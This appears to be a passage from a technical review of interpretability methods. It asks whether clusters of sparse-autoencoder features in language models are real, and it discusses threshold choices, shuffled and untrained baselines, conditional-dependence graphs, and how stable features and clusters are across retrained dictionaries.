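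The SAE's output can also exaggerate changes in the model's activations. When Li converted the strengths of the entering and leaving features back into activations, their combined change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times the size of the actual change. The SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Much of the apparent switching between features therefore comes from the selection rule.

Li studied attribution graphs, whose edges estimate how strongly one feature affects another, and did not cluster features, but the result also matters for clusters based on co-firing. If a feature often lands just above or below the cutoff, small differences in the input decide when it counts as on, which makes its co-firing edges unstable too. Two related features could look unrelated because one regularly takes the other's place. An analyst could test for this by recomputing the similarities from the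 encoder's scores before selection.

The same cutoff accounts for much of the difference between SAEs that Li trained from different random seeds. Writing one SAE's features as combinations of a second SAE's features recovered 85% of an attribution graph between the first SAE's selected features. When the second SAE could use only its own selected features, recovery fell to 47%. Restoring the 10% of its unselected features closest to the cutoff reversed 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random 10%. Most of the missing information was still in the second SAE, in features that its selection rule had set to zero.

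Clustering by decoder cosine avoids activation cutoffs, but it ignores how often features fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature can have the correct direction even though its encoder score is almost never high enough for TopK to select it. A cosine graph treats such a feature the same as one that fires constantly. Removing rarely active features would solve this, but it requires another cutoff.

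### How often studies sweep the cutoff

Many studies vary something other than the cutoff that creates the edges. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) varies the random seed when grouping GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between tokens, at the default resolution of 1. Ten seeds gave similar partitions, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84 relative to the first. But the modularity of 0.283 is no higher than the roughly 0.30 expected for a random graph with the same mean degree, ignoring edge weights. The better evidence for real communities is that all five induction heads, which continue patterns seen earlier in the text, were grouped together in every run.

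*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) links two neurons when the absolute value of their correlation over 1,000 contexts exceeds 0.1. It then runs Louvain 100 times and keeps the partition with the highest modularity. This finds a partition with a good score but doesn't show how much the partitions differ between runs.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) vary the resolution parameter instead of the edge cutoffs. They link neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are repeatedly important for the same predictions, using one minimum count and one minimum z-score. They then pool the communities found at six resolutions and test them by intervention. Together, these communities explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. Some of them appear only at certain resolutions.

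*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) sweeps a cosine cutoff, but uses it to match individual features between SAEs trained from different seeds. The share of stable features necessarily falls as the cutoff rises, while the ranking of the SAE types stays the same. Such a ranking is therefore safer to report than any single percentage.

| Work | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
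| Hu | cosine cutoff, for component sizes | one cutoff per model for communities |
| Balcells and colleagues | Pearson cutoff, for neighbour counts | 0.1 for communities |
| *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* | feature selection, token-graph settings, seeds | ten clusters |
| Droste and colleagues | cosine cutoff, for causal links | no clustering |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | seeds | resolution of 1 |
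| *No Clustering, No Routing* | seeds | correlation cutoff of 0.1 |
| Shilov and colleagues | resolution | minimum count of 5 and z-score of 8 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | cosine cutoff, for matching | no clustering |

Of these works, only Hu's follows the components over nearly the full range of cutoffs, and its nodes are tokens rather than SAE features. Engels and colleagues tried several cutoffs on SAE features and described the results in words, while Deng and colleagues used a correlation cutoff of 0.9. None of the works in this small sample follows feature clusters over the full range of cutoffs.

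A threshold sweep of components takes too little computation to justify leaving it out, because single-linkage clustering finds the components at every cutoff in one pass. Communities take more work, because the analyst has to rerun the algorithm at each cutoff.

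## Feature clusters compared with shuffled, random and untrained baselines

Researchers test whether training produced the groups in a graph by comparing them with results from shuffled labels, random directions or untrained networks. Some of these comparisons are much stricter than others, and on some measures an untrained network scores as high as a trained one.

### Features that fire together and point the same way

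In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li and colleagues asked whether features that fire together also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a collection of text and code, through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 fired in each block of 256 tokens. They computed the phi coefficient for every pair of features, then chose a number of groups and used spectral clustering to divide the features into that many. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

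Two tests compared these groups with the decoder directions. The first clustered the same features by decoder cosine and measured how well the two clusterings agree, using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusterings. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level found after randomly permuting the labels of the cosine clusters. The second test used logistic regression to predict each feature's co-firing group from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level found with random unit vectors in place of the directions.

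These numbers are large partly because the baselines hardly vary when there are 16,384 features. Suppose both clusterings consist of two equal groups. With permuted labels, the mutual information has a standard deviation of about 1/(√2 · n), or 0.00004. A result 954 standard deviations above chance then corresponds to an AMI of only 0.06, with 64% of the features in matching groups instead of 50%. With ten equal groups, the AMI would be about 0.16. So the result isn't a coincidence, but direction may follow co-firing only loosely.

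Both baselines rule out the possibility that feature directions are unrelated to co-firing, but they don't show why the two are related. The uneven spread of the directions, which Li and colleagues document, could be part of the reason. If the axis along which the features spread most also runs from code to prose, both clusterings will divide the dictionary across that axis, even if the features lie evenly along it. Uneven spread alone can't produce the result, because random vectors with the same spread would still be unrelated to co-firing.

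For the same reason, neither test shows that the groups are discrete. Both spectral clustering and logistic regression can divide a continuous cloud. Li and colleagues also compared the dictionary's entropy with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. A lower entropy would mean that the features crowd together more than their covariance requires. They conclude that the features are strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, but they also report a smaller entropy gap in those layers, which by their own definition means less clustering. Their formula for the Gaussian's entropy also gives the log eigenvalues twice the correct weight. Even a correct estimate couldn't distinguish a few broad groups from many small families of near-duplicates.

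Firing rates could also link phi clusters to feature directions. If one feature fires in 1% of blocks and another in 20%, their phi is at most 0.20, even if the rarer feature never fires without the common one. Clustering by phi therefore tends to group features with similar rates. In an SAE from the same layer, Li and colleagues found that direction also varies with rate, with features in the last third of the frequency ranking lying closer to the main axes of the activations. Permuting the labels only among features with similar firing rates would test this explanation.

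Shared document topics probably explain much of the co-firing. Li and colleagues found that different groups dominate in different document types, so another corpus might give other groups. Features that share a topic also tend to point in similar directions, which is more surprising. In a network with random embeddings, the code words "def" and "return" would have unrelated vectors. Their features would fire in the same documents without pointing the same way, unless attention mixed in enough of the surrounding text. The link between co-firing and direction may therefore require training. Running the same analysis on an untrained Gemma would test this.

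### Shuffled weights and untrained weights

Comparisons with untrained networks predate the use of SAEs on language models. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues built graphs from the weights of image classifiers, with neurons as nodes and connection strengths as edge weights. They divided each graph into 12 groups using spectral clustering and measured how much edge weight led out of each group. They compared the trained networks with networks at initialization and with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer.

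All six large networks trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but such differences can be modest. Ten small pruned networks were trained on handwritten digits with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). When each was divided into ten groups, 67% of the average group's edge weight led outside the group, compared with 74% after shuffling. All ten networks were still more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies. With two groups instead of ten, none of the small networks was significantly clusterable.

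In a further experiment, some networks had to add two digits shown side by side, while others had to name the shared class of two digits. The networks that had to add were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves, which makes sense if separate neurons process the two halves of the image.

The untrained and shuffled baselines sometimes led to different conclusions. Small fully connected networks trained with a penalty on large weights became more clusterable than they were at initialization, but less clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves. A few strong connections among many weak ones can make a graph easy to divide, wherever the strong ones are. Someone who compared the trained networks only with untrained ones would therefore mistake a change in the distribution of weights for a change in their arrangement.

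A stricter shuffle further narrows the gap between trained and shuffled networks. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, shuffled only the nonzero weights, so pruned connections stayed pruned. The trained networks were still more clusterable than these shuffled copies. But the copies were more clusterable than ordinary shuffles, especially for networks trained with dropout, so part of the effect comes from which connections survive pruning.

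### Communities in an untrained language model

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) applied the untrained baseline to OLMo 3 7B, using checkpoints from before, during and at the end of pretraining. Their nodes are the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates, not SAE features. At each layer, they correlated the coordinates over the last tokens of 1,000 text samples and kept each coordinate's 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative. They then ran a version of Leiden that compares each group's density with a fixed value, and found between 6 and 87 communities per layer.

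Next, they tested whether the communities reflect how a layer processes its input. They computed each layer's Jacobian, a matrix showing how a small change in each input unit affects each output unit. If the communities reflect this processing, replacing the matrix's entries with averages over pairs of communities should preserve more of the matrix than averaging over random groups of the same size.

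In the untrained model, the communities beat 100 random partitions at all 32 layers, with a median z-score of 19.2, the largest effect among the five models and checkpoints tested. Random partitions are a weak baseline, and the result may be partly mechanical. Before training, most layers pass on the residual stream almost unchanged. If a layer copied every unit exactly, communities that stayed similar between its input and output would preserve far more of the Jacobian than two unrelated random partitions, even if the communities were meaningless. The same random weights also affect which units correlate and which respond similarly to a disturbance.

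The second result concerns units that connect several communities. For each unit i, Fernando and Guitchounts calculated the participation coefficient

pᵢ = 1 − Σ_c (kᵢ_c / kᵢ)²

where kᵢ is the unit's total edge weight and kᵢ_c is the part that leads to community c. A unit with all its edges in one community scores 0, and a unit with edges spread equally over four communities scores 0.75. The team compared the top and bottom 10% of units by how strongly the layer amplifies a change in them. In the untrained model, the two groups did not differ significantly at any layer. Partway through training, the high-participation units had significantly greater amplification at 14 layers, and at the end of pretraining at 24.

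The untrained model already has communities that reflect its layers' responses, so the architecture, its random weights and the text are enough to produce them. But a unit's position between communities predicts amplification only after training. Training could replace all the communities and still leave a high z-score, so the score doesn't show whether they stay the same. An analyst could check this by comparing memberships directly across checkpoints, since the checkpoints have the same units.

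The learned effect is also small. At the end of training, the median difference is 0.25 standard deviations, so a high-participation unit would have the greater amplification about 57% of the time if the values were roughly normal. The number of layers with a significant effect depends heavily on the community method:

| Method | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, end of pretraining | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
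| InfoMap (based on random walks) | 0 of 32 | 4 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Leiden, γ = 1 | 0 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Leiden, γ = 2 | 0 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Leiden with a fixed density | 0 of 32 | 24 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

The effect is absent before training under all four methods, which is the more reliable finding. In Gemma 4 E4B, the effect was significantly positive at 4 of 42 layers and significantly negative at 13, so its direction also varies between models. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs report an untrained baseline whenever possible.

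### Attention heads that share keys and values

Some communities should appear because of the model's architecture. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads in eight sets of four. The heads in a set share the weights that compute keys and values, which determine how a head matches tokens and what information it can copy from them. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) predicted before collecting data that community detection would reflect these sets.

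They measured how strongly each head writes to the residual stream on 50,000 tokens, correlated these strengths after removing the effect of the stream's overall size, and ran Louvain on the positive correlations. For each set of four heads, they then calculated purity, the largest share of the set that lies in one community. Purity averaged 0.795, compared with 0.685 (standard deviation 0.0067) when they shuffled the set labels within each layer.

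The difference is clear, but it doesn't mean that Louvain recovered the eight sets. If each set had its own community, purity would be 1 and shuffled labels would give about 0.38. Shuffled labels instead gave 0.685, close to the 0.675 expected from two equally large communities per layer. The communities are therefore probably much larger than the sets, and heads that share keys and values tend to stay together within them. Putting all heads in one community would also give a purity of 1, so purity has to be compared with the result for shuffled labels.

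*Transformer Connectomics* has a separate problem in how it chooses the resolution parameter γ. The paper describes running Louvain at 16 values of γ from 0.5 to 2.0 and keeping the division with the highest modularity Q(γ). Raising γ only increases the penalty, so every division's score falls and the best attainable score can't rise. In the six-feature graph with a cutoff of 0.4, the best division is the same two groups at γ = 0.5, 1 and 2, but its score falls from 0.61 to 0.36 to −0.14. Applied literally, the rule selects γ = 0.5, the lowest value tested, unless Louvain misses the best division there.

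The paper doesn't report which γ it selected, but its modularity scores don't fit this rule. A single group containing every head has Q = 1 − γ, so the highest score in the sweep must be at least 0.5. But for GPT-2 small, the paper reports 0.176 with trained weights and 0.008 with random weights. The team may have generated divisions at different γ but scored them all at γ = 1, which would explain the lower scores. The rule would then be reasonable, but it would amount to 16 attempts to maximize ordinary modularity, with the usual resolution limit.

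The team also compared trained and random versions of GPT-2 small on a known circuit of 26 heads with seven roles, which helps the model work out who receives something in a sentence. They measured how well communities matched roles using normalized mutual information, which isn't corrected for chance. The score was 0.37 to 0.41 in the trained model and 0.05 in the random one. But permuting the roles among the 26 heads in the trained model gives about 0.17, so the comparison with the random model overstates the improvement.

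That permutation isn't strict enough either. The roles occur at different depths, and heads in the same layer have strongly correlated activity, so communities that reflected only depth would still partly match the roles. Permuting roles among heads at similar depths would be a better test, although with 26 heads, few such swaps are possible.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Using SAE features adds another step at which structure can arise. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and their experiments include several possible baselines for clusters. They scored single features rather than clusters, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each network works.

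| Network | Token embeddings | Other weights | Groups that could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings kept | trained | random, on the trained scale | similar tokens, shared topics |
| Fully re-randomized | random, on the trained scale | random, on the trained scale | shared topics, effects of the tokenizer |
| Original initialization | untrained | untrained | shared topics, effects of the tokenizer |
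| Control | new random vector at each occurrence | trained | groups unrelated to token identity |

If the trained embeddings place Monday close to Tuesday, random layers partly preserve this, because multiplying vectors by a large random matrix changes the angles between them only slightly. A weekday cluster in a network with trained embeddings and random layers would therefore still come from training, and an analyst would be wrong to dismiss the same cluster in the trained network because the "random" one also has it. The fully re-randomized network avoids this problem because its embeddings are random too.

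The weights at the original initialization can differ greatly in size from the trained ones, which changes the scale of the activations. If an analyst counts a feature as on when its strength exceeds 1, as Li and colleagues did in Gemma, the same cutoff could select far more or far fewer firings in the untrained network than in the trained one.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and asked a language model to explain them. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the explanations predicted the firing of trained and random features about equally well, while explanations of the control's features predicted firing at near chance. In the smallest models, random features scored lower than trained ones, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier test on a one-layer model.

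But the features in trained and random networks differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread increases in later layers of trained networks but stays low in random networks, so most features there respond to one token or a few. Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* give this as the reason for the similar scores, since a feature that fires on one token is the easiest kind to explain. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

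This reply is more reassuring about single features than about clusters. Features for "def", "return" and "import" fire in the same documents in any network that keeps tokens distinct, so a random network can produce a cluster of code features even if none of them are abstract, at least when the graph measures co-firing over long blocks of text.

For directions, the evidence points the other way. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two sets of SAEs trained the same way at ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, one set on the trained model and one on a randomly initialized copy. The paper measures how unevenly leverage is spread across features, where a feature has lower leverage if many others share its direction. In the trained model's SAEs, leverage was more uneven at all ten layers than would be expected without special structure, while in the random model's SAEs it was almost exactly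 at the expected level. This is good evidence that fitting an SAE doesn't by itself create the extra unevenness, although it comes from a single pair of models.

However, uneven leverage is not the same as clustering. With 64 features per dimension, as here, seven identical features added to an otherwise even dictionary would each have only about 10% less leverage than the rest. The measure could therefore miss the small families an analyst is looking for. Clustering the same pairs of dictionaries would be a more direct test.

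### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. In a softer version, each direction can turn during training as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at least 0.8. The softer version reached 0.88 on an interpretability score and 0.79 on reconstruction, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 for ordinary training. With fully fixed directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58.

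In the version with fixed random directions, features can form groups by cosine only by chance. At one sparsity setting, its best single feature for a concept still classified text as accurately as a trained SAE's, with a score of 0.70, so good scores for single features are not evidence that the decoder contains groups. The softer version can form real groups, because each feature can turn about 37° from its starting direction (a cosine of 0.8). Two perpendicular features can turn towards each other until their cosine is 0.96, and features in a large family that turn towards one common direction can reach a cosine of about 0.36 with each other. The softer version's high scores therefore don't show that clusters are unnecessary or meaningless.

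The team's simulation could provide a cleaner baseline. They generated activations from 3,200 true features, which had random directions in 100 dimensions and fired independently of one another. When firing rates varied widely, three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained 71% of the variance. Since the true features have no groups, clustering the learned dictionaries would show which groups SAE training creates by itself.

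Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluations, not SAEs themselves. Other tests do separate learned dictionaries from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses sets of active features to find corresponding entries in collections such as medical vocabularies. The score is 1 if the correct match ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. On three biomedical tasks, the learned dictionary beat a random one of the same size by 0.10 to 0.13, with rare features given the same extra weight in both. The baseline is imperfect because 11% of the random features never fired on a calibration sample. But these tasks use patterns across many features, so they are closer to clustering than tests of single features.

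How long the SAE trained may also matter. Liu found in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that SAEs can reconstruct activations well before their directions match those of a second training run any better than random dictionaries do. In a small arithmetic model, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the match kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the random level. A cosine graph made from an SAE that stopped training early may therefore contain mostly random directions, even if its reconstruction error is low.

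### Which baseline is strong enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, not only against sampling error. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. Such tests are needed for more than clusters. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports that random data can produce results similar to those of an award-winning study of concept geometry.

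Permuted labels and uniformly random directions are too weak as baselines for most claims about feature clusters. Hardly anyone doubts that related features are somewhat more similar than unrelated ones, and with thousands of features even a slight tendency gives a very large z-score. A useful baseline reproduces the effect of an ordinary explanation a sceptic would propose, such as firing rates, topics or depth, and the result should include how much the real features still differ from that baseline.

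An untrained network is a stronger baseline for testing whether training created a group, but the comparison doesn't show what kind of structure training created. If a group appears only in the trained network, training might have produced separate clusters, or just a long continuous axis that the clustering algorithm split in two. Also comparing the trained dictionary with a covariance-matched null can help distinguish these cases.

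The comparison with an untrained network should also examine the group itself instead of a score for the whole graph. For example, an analyst could find the features for the seven day names in the trained and untrained networks' dictionaries and check whether they form a group in each. Fully random embeddings give the day names unrelated vectors, so if the features group by decoder cosine only in the trained network, that would be good evidence of learning. Grouping them by co-firing over long blocks of text would be much weaker evidence, because texts that mention Monday often mention Tuesday too.

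A group that passes these tests may still play no part in the model's computation. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computation. Training could give the weekdays similar directions because they appear in similar contexts, even if no later layer uses their grouping.

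## Whether clusters survive new data and retrained dictionaries

A cluster that beats its baselines in one analysis may still depend on the sampled text or on the particular SAE. To test this, researchers rebuild the feature graph on new text or retrain the SAE. Most retraining studies track single features, so they give only indirect evidence about clusters.

### Building a graph of conditional dependence

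A conditional dependence graph connects two features only if one still helps predict the other when the activations of the rest are known. It therefore leaves out pairs that correlate only because both are related to a third feature. Masuda and colleagues explain that a zero in the inverse covariance matrix means two variables have no linear dependence given the others.

For 131,072 features this matrix has 17 billion entries, so it is easier to run a separate regression for each feature. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) shows that this approach recovers sparse graphs from normally distributed data, even with many more variables than observations. The approach can also limit the probability of falsely joining separate components, the error that causes clusters to merge in thresholded graphs.

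A preliminary experiment applied the approach to an SAE with 131,072 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using web text from the FineWeb collection. It had five steps:

1. Sample the features' activations on random stretches of text.
2. Correlate the features and keep the strongest statistically significant candidates for each one.
3. Predict each feature j from its candidates k by choosing the weights β that minimize

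   (1/2T) Σₜ (aⱼₜ − β₀ − Σₖ βⱼₖaₖₜ)² + λ Σₖ |βⱼₖ|

   where aⱼₜ is the strength of feature j on token t. The last term, called an L1 penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero.
4. Add an edge if each of the two features has a nonzero weight in the other's regression.
5. Repeat everything on 30 random samples, and run each sample again with every feature's activations shuffled separately.

In the earlier case, features i and j are related only through k, with correlations of 0.5 with k and 0.25 with each other. In an unpenalized regression of i on j and k, the weight of j is (0.25 − 0.5 · 0.5)/(1 − 0.5²) = 0, so the graph has only the two edges to k.

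The penalty works less well with near-duplicates. If two candidates carry almost the same information, the regression tends to keep one and drop the other, and it may do the opposite on a new sample. A real relationship with a group of similar features can then look like several unstable edges.

### The number of repeats is also a threshold

| Edge appears in at least | Edges, real data | Edges expected by chance | Estimated share of false edges |
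|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 runs | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 runs | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 runs | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 runs | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 runs | 302 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst still has to choose a row, and the choice changes the graph much as a similarity cutoff would. Requiring two runs instead of one lowers the mean degree from 3.1 to 0.87, below the point where a random graph loses its giant component. But each row has an estimated error rate, whereas a cosine cutoff of 0.4 doesn't indicate how many edges are false. The experiment allowed up to 10% false edges, so it required two runs.

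The shuffled runs matter because chance edges fall much more often on some pairs than on others, probably those whose features fire more often. If chance edges fell evenly on all pairs, only about two of the 196,273 would appear in a second run, instead of 1,981.

The 96% in the first row is too high. In that row the real data have only 8,336 more edges than the shuffled data, but in the second row they have 55,066 more. Since every edge in the second row is also in the first, at least a quarter of the first row's edges are probably real. The shuffled data may overstate the number of chance edges because, in the real data, genuine partners take some of the places in the regressions that chance partners fill after shuffling.

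A "false" edge here means one that shuffled data would also produce, so the edge between the two chess features discussed earlier can pass the test. The regression removes that edge if the candidates include a feature that fires throughout chess texts. Otherwise, the edge may keep appearing in new samples.

### What remained after 30 runs

The 302 edges connect only 227 features, 98 of them in the largest component. Smaller components include one with nine features for possessive pronouns, one with nine for forms of "to be", one with seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb, and one with five for "has been". Many tiny components consist mostly of near-duplicates with high decoder cosines, and the experiment's author set these aside.

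The largest component here contains 43% of the features, whereas in a random graph with the same number of linked features and edges it would contain more than 90%. The edges are therefore concentrated in separate groups, although the near-duplicates cause some of this concentration.

Community detection also found groups inside the 98-feature component, but they were less coherent. Many had a member that didn't fit, and some mixed technical jargon, legal language and code. The small grammatical components look better, but the requirement of 30 runs favors them, because every sample of English contains "has been", while a feature for a rare concept may not fire often enough in all 30.

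The author lists several further limits. SAE activations are not normally distributed, so the result only approximates a conditional-dependence graph. Edges can form only between pairs that pass the correlation screen, several settings still need tuning, and each sample was shuffled only once. Most importantly, the edges' stability under resampling of one dataset does not show whether the features are faithful to the model.

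*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, an ICML 2026 paper, adds a second corpus, WMDP-bio, which consists of biology texts. The graphs from the two corpora shared some organization, but some was specific to each corpus. Neither decoder cosine nor raw correlation explained the graphs well. The shared organization is stronger evidence for the clusters than agreement across resamples of one corpus, because the text itself changed. The corpus-specific organization is harder to interpret, because features may relate differently in biology texts or may fire too rarely in one corpus for the method to detect the edge between them.

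### Small changes in wording

The set of active features can change even between nearly identical sentences. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel" for 200 nouns with up to five adjectives. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun. If features combined like items in a bag, the adjectives would only have added features.

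Many of these features had already been active in earlier layers. About 80% of those had scores close to zero on the noun, so they had dropped out without strong suppression. This resembles Li's finding for TopK SAEs, where some loss is unavoidable because the number of active features is fixed.

Groups based on one prompt, such as those of Deng and colleagues, are the most sensitive to wording, and adding an adjective could change them. Similarities computed from a large corpus should be more stable because they average over many wordings.

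### Features in retrained dictionaries

Retraining an SAE from a different random seed often gives different features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Other studies have found agreement ranging from almost none to nearly 90%. All figures below count two features as a match if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7.

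| Work | Model and dictionary | Required matches | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,384 features | at least 95% of 95 other SAEs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, 64 active | both of two other SAEs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 features, 256 active | both of two other SAEs | 3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini embeddings, 4,096 features | one other SAE | 87% |
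| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini embeddings, 32,768 features | one other SAE | 54% |

The 3% is low partly because most features in that dictionary rarely or never fire, but even among the others only about 16% are stable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a higher figure of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is the average cosine similarity after pairing each feature with one partner, not the share of features that match. An average of 0.80 could mean that 70% of the pairs are identical and the other 30% have a cosine similarity of 0.33.

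A group of features is less likely to reappear intact than a single feature, because every member has to reappear. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, a feature reappears in another SAE with an average probability of 0.75. If seven weekday features each reappeared independently with that probability, all seven would reappear only 13% of the time. With a probability of 0.95 each, all seven would reappear 70% of the time. Real features probably don't reappear independently, and most reappear either almost always or almost never, so a group's chances depend heavily on which features it contains.

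Features with close neighbours are more likely to be stable across dictionaries. Lim and colleagues measured crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. When the team randomly rotated the other dictionary, which kept its geometry but broke its correspondence with the first, crowding predicted matches no better than chance. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best match showed almost no correlation.

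This is encouraging for clusters based on decoder cosine, since their members are crowded by definition. It doesn't show that each feature has the same neighbours in the retrained dictionary, or that the cluster has the same boundaries. The matched features may also play different roles in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output.

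### When a group returns but its members do not

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that a region of activation space can be stable even if the features in it are not. About 10% of the GPT-2 features reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs. But the main directions these features spanned in one SAE also described the unstable features of other SAEs well.

A simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, shows how this can happen. Retrained SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of directions can span the same plane. For example, one SAE might place three features 120° apart in the plane, and another might place its three 60° further round. Each feature's best match then has a cosine of 0.5, which is below the cutoff.

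But those three features have cosines of −0.5 with one another, so a cosine graph would not connect them. In a tight cluster, where all directions lie within about 26° of each other, a retrained SAE that covers the same region would normally have a match above 0.7 for each member. The result therefore applies mainly to broad regions that cosine clustering would miss. The region in GPT-2 is also very large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so the result is not evidence that small families return as groups.

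Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, offer a way to compare groups directly. Each feature gets a weight aᵢ, its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. An optimization then moves all the weight from one dictionary to the other, preferring similar features. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from feature i to feature j, the share of group I that goes to group J is

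θ = Σ_{i∈I, j∈J} Pᵢⱼ / Σ_{i∈I} aᵢ

If seven weekday features carry 1% of the weight and 0.8% goes to the other SAE's weekday group, θ is 0.8. The group can score highly even if one feature has split into three. An analyst should still compare θ with the value for random groups of similar weight. The result also depends on the similarity measure, because two features can have the same direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion but have orthogonal directions.

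### Dictionaries of different sizes

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models, Gemini and Nemotron, that turn a whole text into one vector. At a cosine cutoff of 0.7, 73% of the directions in Gemini's 4,096-feature dictionary and 69% in Nemotron's had a match in every larger dictionary. For the 32,768-feature dictionaries, the shares were 48% and 39%. SAEs of equal size trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

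The paper also varied the cosine cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8. At 0.5, two directions can be up to 60° apart and still count as the same feature, while at 0.8 the limit is 37°. Even at 0.5, chance is not a plausible explanation for the matches, because the best match among 131,072 evenly spread random directions in 3,072 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.08.

A lower cutoff normally gives more matches. It may not under a stricter rule that counts only pairs with no competing match, because a lower cutoff also admits more competitors. When the paper matched the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by activation correlation, lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the number of matched features from about 11,000 to about 27,000, or from 8% to 21% of each dictionary.

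A cluster can disappear in a larger dictionary even though its features remain. In a Gemini dictionary of 2,048 features, one direction is roughly 0.85 times a direction for words beginning with "ab" plus 0.36 times a general direction for "a". Another combines "ap" and "a" in similar proportions. The shared "a" component alone gives these two directions a cosine of about 0.12. In the largest dictionary, "a", "ab" and "ap" each have their own direction, so the "ab" and "ap" directions no longer share that component. Across 231 pairs of such prefix features, the median cosine fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072.

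A cluster of this kind could reappear with every seed at one dictionary size and disappear at another. But the example covers only one family, and the larger SAE also allowed twice as many active features, so dictionary size may not be the only cause.

### Stable but wrong

Repeating an analysis shows how much its result varies, but not whether the result is systematically wrong. For example, if retrained SAEs reproduce two small feature families joined by one edge, modularity maximization can merge them every time because of its resolution limit.

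The choice of SAE can also increase agreement while reducing accuracy. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 81% of features were stable in SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. But the ReLU SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. In both this study and that of Lim and colleagues, SAEs with different seeds were also trained on the same text in the same order, so their agreement may partly reflect that order.

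Instability also does not prove that a feature is false. The 20 features in the simulated plane were real, but the SAEs failed to recover them individually.

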